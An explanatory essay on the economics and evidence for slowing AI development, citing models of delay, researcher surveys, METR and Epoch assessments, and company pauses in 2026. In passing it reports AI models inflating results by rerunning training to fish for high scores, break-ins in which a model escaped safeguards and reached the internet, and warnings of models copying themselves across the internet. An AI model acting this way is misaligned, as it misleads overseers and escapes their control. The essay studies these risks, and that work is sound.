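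Acemoglu and Lensman reach this result without assuming any dislike of risk. Their planner cares only about the average outcome and is cautious because some mistakes are permanent. They also find that, if a disaster would do great damage, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. This is because its potential for damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short early delay loses little of the total.

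Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A regulator can help by banning its use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

An important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Supporters of acceleration tend to think that people discover a technology's faults by using it. If they are right, limiting adoption would slow learning, and the best path would involve more early use. The model is also about adoption, whereas most of the 2026 dispute is about development, so it makes a better case for releasing AI in stages than for slowing its training.

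### Growing out of danger

All of these models assume that people who leave the new technology alone are safe from catastrophe. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm, drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, and every year that it has them carries some risk of catastrophe, which they call state risk. If technology stood still, this risk would continue, and over a long enough time catastrophe would become certain. At 0.1% a year, for example, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

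Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if it reaches a level of technology at which the risk of catastrophe keeps falling. The faster it passes through the dangerous levels, the fewer years it spends at each one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect later levels of technology to be safer because people will be richer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies for the goods they bring, but as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, like pollution in an industrialising country. It falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the curvature of utility, the same parameter that made the society in Jones's model cautious about AI, is above 1.

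In one worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If all technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same assumptions, stopping all technological progress for one year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. A one-year pause in AI alone would offset that loss by cutting the risk from AI by 0.1 points.

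Much of the risk from AI may also be of a different kind, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. It comes from developing something new, such as a model whose behaviour nobody yet understands. If each new model carries a fixed risk, building the same models faster leaves the total risk unchanged. If developing many at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, going faster raises the total unless people respond with stricter safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes speed more likely to help, but they call the overall effect ambiguous. If transition risk were the only risk, the safest course would be to stop AI development permanently.

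Their main result concerns speeding up all technologies together. They also give a counterexample in which safety measures improve as time passes, no matter how fast technology advances. Danger can then grow faster than safety improves, and acceleration can turn a future that people might survive into one that they certainly won't. The counterexample is close to Amodei's case for pacing.

The writer James Pethokoukis used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to defend faster AI development in his newsletter post *AI acceleration* (2025), concluding that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all." This goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A limit on frontier AI would also leave most other technologies free to advance. Pethokoukis could reply that AI speeds up those technologies too, including vaccines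 and defences against cyberattacks, but their model doesn't test whether this is true.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond sensibly as people get richer, though they accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. A commenter on an early draft, in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of growth usually minimises the risk, and that it "may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between the two. AI that automates research might well push growth above that rate.

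### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though every second of delay forfeits about 100 trillion potential lives, on the more cautious of his estimates. That figure reflects how many people civilisation could support if it spread through nearby galaxies. Such a civilisation could last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste almost none of its potential, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

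In the break-even rule, this makes d about one billionth a year. The wasted time is then negligible, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the threshold at p = 10% is 0.09 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore accept long delays, but only if they reduce the risk from AI faster than other risks accumulate.

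The argument assumes that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Many people reject this, since nobody is there to suffer the loss. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already noted that this view instead favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

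### Timing superintelligence for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom develops this view in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which opponents of AI development sometimes use, because forgoing AI is not safe either: everyone now alive will otherwise die of something.

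His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years to the average life, that threshold would fall to 33%.

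Few people in the 2026 dispute want AI development to stop forever, so Bostrom's models of waiting are more relevant. In the first of them, people die at a constant rate until the launch, and safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives these delays:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
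| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon finishes the job. Long delays make sense only in between.

The formula overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5% a year to give a life expectancy of 40 years. Most deaths actually come in old age, and only about 0.75% of people die in a year. Over a short delay, about three times as many people die before the launch in his model as would in the real world. This can change when it is best to launch. If the risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately, but with the real death rate it is to wait between four and five years.

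Bostrom adds that discounting future years favours a later launch, because the centuries of extra life would mostly come far in the future. The exception is if life after the launch would be so much better that impatience to start it outweighs this effect. He says risk aversion also favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

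Bostrom's most realistic models let the pace of safety work vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest in the first weeks or months after they have a finished system to study, and more slowly once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore often recommends a pause of months or a few years once the system is finished, and in some scenarios he would speed up development to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's reasoning is similar, but he thinks the time to slow down has already come. The July break-ins are a problem for Bostrom's plan, because a pause before release protects nobody if the system can escape from the company testing it.

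The best date for superintelligence varies from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones found that people with low incomes should accept more risk for the sake of growth. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would then have a reason to hurry. This complicates the common view of acceleration as a rich investors' cause, though it assumes that the poor would get the new medicine.

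Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing AI work into the military or becoming a permanent ban. He finds a pause most attractive when a leading company uses some of its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

Many readers were hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent". At 58, he is older than most of the people whose interests Bostrom weighs, so he should be more impatient than they are. But he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone can accept that only living people count and still oppose acceleration if they think the risk is very high and that more time would reduce it.

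A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration, although he thought it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems and had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his whole position. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", and he wanted to know what it implies. He also agreed that living people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children.

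This last concession matters because most parents want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. A parent with these wishes may put great weight on avoiding extinction without thinking about distant galaxies. Bostrom replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That addresses care for particular relatives, but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he leaves out of the calculation.

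### Differences of value and differences of fact

Some inputs to these models are value judgments that no experiment could settle, such as whether possible people count, whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and how much priority the worst off should have. Others are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer, such as how likely catastrophe is, how much safer a year of delay would make AI, and whether AI could greatly lengthen life. The curvature of utility involves both fact and value. Economists estimate it from the choices people make about their own money and safety, but applying the result to a gamble with everyone's life is an ethical decision.

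Values also affect who would accept the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish decision-makers who want to survive should accept even more risk. A head of state or chief executive might believe the same forecasts as the public and still want to launch earlier than the public would.

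In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulated a slowdown using the AI Futures Project's assumptions. In the simulation, the slowdown reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lost 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. Gan reports the two results separately and leaves readers to decide whether the lower risk is worth the loss. The numbers depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

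For short delays, the difference in values often doesn't matter. With a 10% risk, the two voters disagree about a one-year delay only if it would cut the risk by between 0.009 and 0.68 percentage points. Both should wait if it would cut the risk by more, and both should launch if it would raise the risk, perhaps because a more reckless rival got ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which would put the reduction well above this range. Huang thinks progress itself makes AI safer, which would mean that delay would increase the risk, so the two could disagree about pacing even if they held the same values.

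Values matter much more for a long ban. About a third of the people now alive will die in the next 40 years, so for the voter who cares only about them, a 40-year ban loses about 33% of the value of success. If the risk starts at 10%, the ban would have to cut it by 45 percentage points, which is impossible, so no amount of safety research could justify the ban to him. The voter who cares about the distant future loses about 0.4% of the value of success, and a cut of less than half a percentage point would be enough for her.

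## How dangerous and how fast experts expect AI to be

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 1%, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* People whose estimates differ this much would disagree about slowing AI even if they had the same values.

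### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. Almost 3,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that together they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. A year earlier, the answer to the same question was about 2060. When AI Impacts asked the nearly identical-sounding question of when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, so respondents evidently had no settled forecast.

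Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of the experts surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

At least one of these forecasts was too slow. The researchers gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could download an open model and fine-tune it unaided, but by 2026 AI agents were running much longer training experiments than that. A newer standing panel of several hundred experts, which the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in 2025, was split about the near future. In the first results, panellists gave roughly a one in four chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and about the same chance to a slow one, in which it remains a useful assistant.

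To find out what lay behind such differences, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

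The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and preferred to wait.

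The table gives average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
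| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups differ little on whether advanced AI will want to preserve itself. They differ much more on whether people could switch it off anyway and whether today's methods will lead to advanced AI. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

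Overall, 43% of respondents thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth thought both. Someone can find the warnings exaggerated and still want people working on the problem. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things to achieve them, such as staying switched on. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. "Scalable oversight" covers methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved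 AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Selection could explain why respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. People who already worry about AI may read more about it, while people who find the first article unconvincing may stop there. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, whose members know the terms and take the danger seriously. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. A sceptic could even argue that concern comes from knowing too little about ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about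 it.

Field's survey included an experiment on whether information creates concern. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that information creates concern, because the reading took less than five minutes and each text had only about 22 readers among the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey. A better test would follow the same researchers for several years, before and after they studied the subject.

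### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines what experts say when they talk at length on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI from the transcripts, along with the premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, and added premises that speakers needed but left unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third merged their answers. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

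The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, from which the pair's other disagreements followed. Causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots but 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of the premises. Current facts made up 19% of the roots and values 11%, both less than their share of the premises.

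LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how suddenly the danger would come and whether anyone could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, in a world full of other AI systems that can counter a bad one. For example, a personal AI assistant would screen out manipulative messages the way a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

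Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate on existential risk as "design versus emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, with behaviour they can anticipate and control. Some add that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Field found nearly the same division in a questionnaire of mostly far less famous people, which makes the division more believable.

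Koçak and colleagues also conclude that moral conflict explains little of the disagreement. This is plausible for the dispute over whether AI could destroy humanity, but it does not carry over to the dispute over slowing AI. No guest defends extinction, so values can explain little of a disagreement about how likely it is. Values matter when people decide how much risk to accept in return for longer lives or greater wealth, but the study compared beliefs about danger, not about policies. Guests also left 42.5% of their value premises unsaid, so the models had to supply them. Koçak and colleagues reply that opponents who spent months on a joint study, known as an adversarial collaboration, came to the same conclusion.

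When guests discussed AI companions, far fewer pairs truly contradicted each other, and values and definitions seemed to matter more. Guests disagreed partly about what counts as a real relationship. That sample was too small to establish the difference statistically.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two long essays from April 2025 used these beliefs to describe opposing futures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, follows an imaginary American AI company month by month. In early 2026, its AI makes its research about 50% faster. In 2027 the company automates programming, which makes its research about four times as fast, and later that year AI systems take over the research itself and make it about 50 times as fast. Superintelligence follows within months. In one ending, the company and the government keep going for fear of China, and the AI kills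 everyone. In the other, they slow down in time to fix its alignment. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this to happen, although their median estimates were later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing methods from building useful products, and both from the slow adoption of those methods and products by people and organisations. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to reorganise buildings and work around small electric motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, regulation and the need for practical experience slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, because people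 can limit what even a very capable system has access to. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks than restrict who may develop AI.

The two teams later agreed on a fair amount in a joint article, but their views imply different policies. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, a government might have a few months to act and would have to prepare in advance, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it can watch how people use AI and correct problems as they appear.

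Slow adoption protects people more from harms that come through use, such as mass unemployment, than from accidents inside the company that builds the model. The July break-ins began during an internal test, so they did not depend on customers adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address that kind of danger through good security, by restricting what a system can reach, monitoring it, and having ways to shut it off. The July incident shows that a leading developer failed to do this, but not that it is impossible.

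LeCun's doubts are about the technology itself. On Fridman's podcast in 2024, he argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large language model of that time took in from text. He also argued that errors accumulate because a model writes one word after another, and each word has some chance of leading it off course. If that chance were 0.1% per word, a model would write 1,000 words without an error 37% of the time, but 10,000 words only about once in 22,000 attempts.

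Progress since then has gone against LeCun's argument about errors. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 40 minutes for 2024 and 12 hours for early 2026. Errors don't accumulate as LeCun described if a system can test its work and fix it. METR's tasks are mostly software, though, so they provide little evidence about his point on the physical world. If he is right about that, language models may run into limits whether or not today's developers are restricted, and the eventual danger may come from other kinds of systems.

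### The 2026 evidence on automated research

*AI 2027* depends on AI systems taking over AI research, and in 2026 the companies began publishing figures on how far this had gone. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reported that the company's agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

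People who expect rapid self-improvement can point out that the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, while those who expect slow change can note that the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks, even though all the tasks were short and staff had thought them suitable to hand over.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time on AI chips and no internet access, and had to think up ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much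 its method slowed training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored high by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company whose AI does this has to check all of the AI's work, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

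Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. They tested only one discovery, on a budget of thousands of dollars, and frontier companies can spend vastly more on a question.

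*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, draws on two similar case studies. Agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's human authors then judged the result. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected the research both times. Epoch AI also tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

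METR's staff saw a similar gap when they added tasks that need judgement to their tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. METR's own headline instead emphasised rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

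AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do it alone. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time coding and running experiments, and 40% deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole job takes 46% as long, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to do at least three-quarters of the judgement. These shares are invented, but they show how AI could double the speed of research and still fail the test at Epoch AI. The fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027* requires AI to become good at judgement too, and people who expect AI to remain a normal technology doubt that this will happen soon.

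### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 trying to measure the speed-up, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

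The published case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

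Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including whether anything is likely to stop the acceleration. METR reports that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

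The twofold speed-up alarmed Zvi Mowshowitz. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts it several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* and says a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement. He gives weight to the fact that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this. He also reports that METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up, which makes it harder to dismiss their finding as what they wanted to see. A sceptic can accept the twofold figure but reject the extrapolation, because the finding covers tasks with clear goals, which AI already does well, and one doubling does not show that another will follow.

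Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version Anthropic showed METR put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

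In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk of the models acting against people's wishes in high-stakes settings was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

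Opponents of restrictions can cite both reviews because outside assessors found the catastrophic risk low each time, although the earlier review relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. The reviews can also support slowing AI down. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it should rise as the models improve, and METR found them improving about twice as fast as before.

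### Why one probability of doom can mislead

People in this debate often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability poorly expresses what experts know.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so your evidence supports rolling a star only to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and he calls the resulting 4/6 Plausibility. You might estimate the chance of a star at 1/3 from the sides you have seen, but the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes as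 you see more sides. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI comes from this kind of ignorance.

He would have each expert divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and what they don't know. The expert's p(doom) is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert with 25% for and 75% against has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. The first claims to understand the risk well, while the second claims to know almost nothing about it. A policymaker might start preparing for a catastrophe after hearing the first expert, but fund research after hearing the second.

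Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have equally strong evidence for catastrophe, say 0.05%, if the sceptics also had a lot of evidence against it and the concerned group had almost none. They would then disagree about how reassuring the evidence is and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups to divide their estimates this way, so these splits are only possibilities. Lohn's suggestion that superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions, are much less certain of extinction than their median estimate of 0.38% suggests is also a guess.

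Combining experts' estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they consider everything else unknown, their evidence adds up and the combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead confident that the remaining 85% and 80% count against a catastrophe, one standard formula gives about 4%. Interviewers rarely ask experts which of these they mean. Lohn proposes that, in addition to the usual question, they ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

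His method has weaknesses, some of which he admits. Different formulas for combining experts' judgments can give different answers, sometimes strange ones, and experts would still be putting numbers on things they cannot measure. Experts also have more practice with probabilities. A government choosing between launching and waiting has to decide despite its ignorance, and probability is the usual way to do that.

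A p(doom) estimate also leaves out what policy the expert assumes. An expert may give a low number because they expect governments to slow AI development, and others may then cite that number to argue against a slowdown.

Under the break-even rule from the comparison of benefits and catastrophe, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay depends little on how large the risk is. For the voter who cares only about people alive today, it is about 0.76 percentage points if the risk is 0.1%, and about 0.57 points if the risk is 25%. At 0.1%, the required cut is larger than the whole risk, so this voter should never wait. At 25%, he should wait if a year of safety work would remove about a fortieth of the risk, but he can't tell from a p(doom) whether it would.

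## What extra time would buy

Nobody knows how much of the risk a year of safety work would remove. A slowdown makes AI safer only if three things happen, all of which critics doubt: it delays dangerous capabilities, people use the delay well, and the results still hold once development speeds up again.

### How much time a limit gains

Companies do many kinds of work at once, so a limit on one kind usually delays them by less time than the limit lasts. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, most people thought companies would need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway. According to Astral Codex Ten, a six-month halt to training would therefore have changed little. Lifland similarly expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only days.

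OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was also partial. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would delay only later ones.

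### What people would do with it

Amodei writes that the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer when models were as weak as they were in 2023, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Nora Belrose made a similar argument in 2023. She thought that alignment research done before there were interesting AI systems to study, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had roughly described the direction later research took. Belrose, however, was arguing against any pause. If researchers learn more from better models, they will learn more still from next year's, so this argument alone never gives a reason to slow down. Amodei wants to slow down now because he thinks seriously dangerous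 models could be six to twelve months away.

His argument about 2023 also applies mainly to technical research. Governments could have used the time to hire staff and prepare, even without a better model to experiment on. The think tank IFP lists similar work that the United States could do now. It wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It also proposes building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Such defences take time to build, and faster AI progress would leave less time. Much of this preparation would be useful whatever form the danger took, even if rules written in 2023 would have addressed the wrong dangers, as Amodei could argue.

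OpenAI's pause shows what a company does with a few weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's work on securing its research environments, monitoring its models' written reasoning and improving alignment. The new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (roughly "Slamming on the brakes") that OpenAI estimates monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

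These are real improvements, but outsiders could not check whether they were enough. Some commenters suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Embedded evaluators could help with this. The improvements were also incomplete, and OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Supporters of a slowdown would say OpenAI needed longer, while a sceptic might say short pauses mostly fix whatever caused the last incident.

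### Whether waiting leaves enough margin

People who want to stop now can agree that stronger models are better to study, but they object that nobody knows which model will be too strong. Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can't see the edge. He thought Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h, and that the driver should stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before using new models for research, Häggström (2026) revised the speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the level he fears, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

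A supporter of pacing can reply that testing each new model reveals more about where the dangers lie, and that people would learn less if development stopped. This argument holds if the tests themselves are safe and people can stop quickly when one goes badly. However, the July break-ins happened during a test. Stopping also takes time, because governments have to agree, companies have to secure their models against theft, and thousands of employees have to change what they are doing.

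Some failures might be impossible to reverse. According to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warned in October that AI models could start to copy themselves across the internet "within months". The company thought this was most likely on devices such as smart ovens and televisions, which have no central off switch. Pausing training afterwards would not remove the copies.

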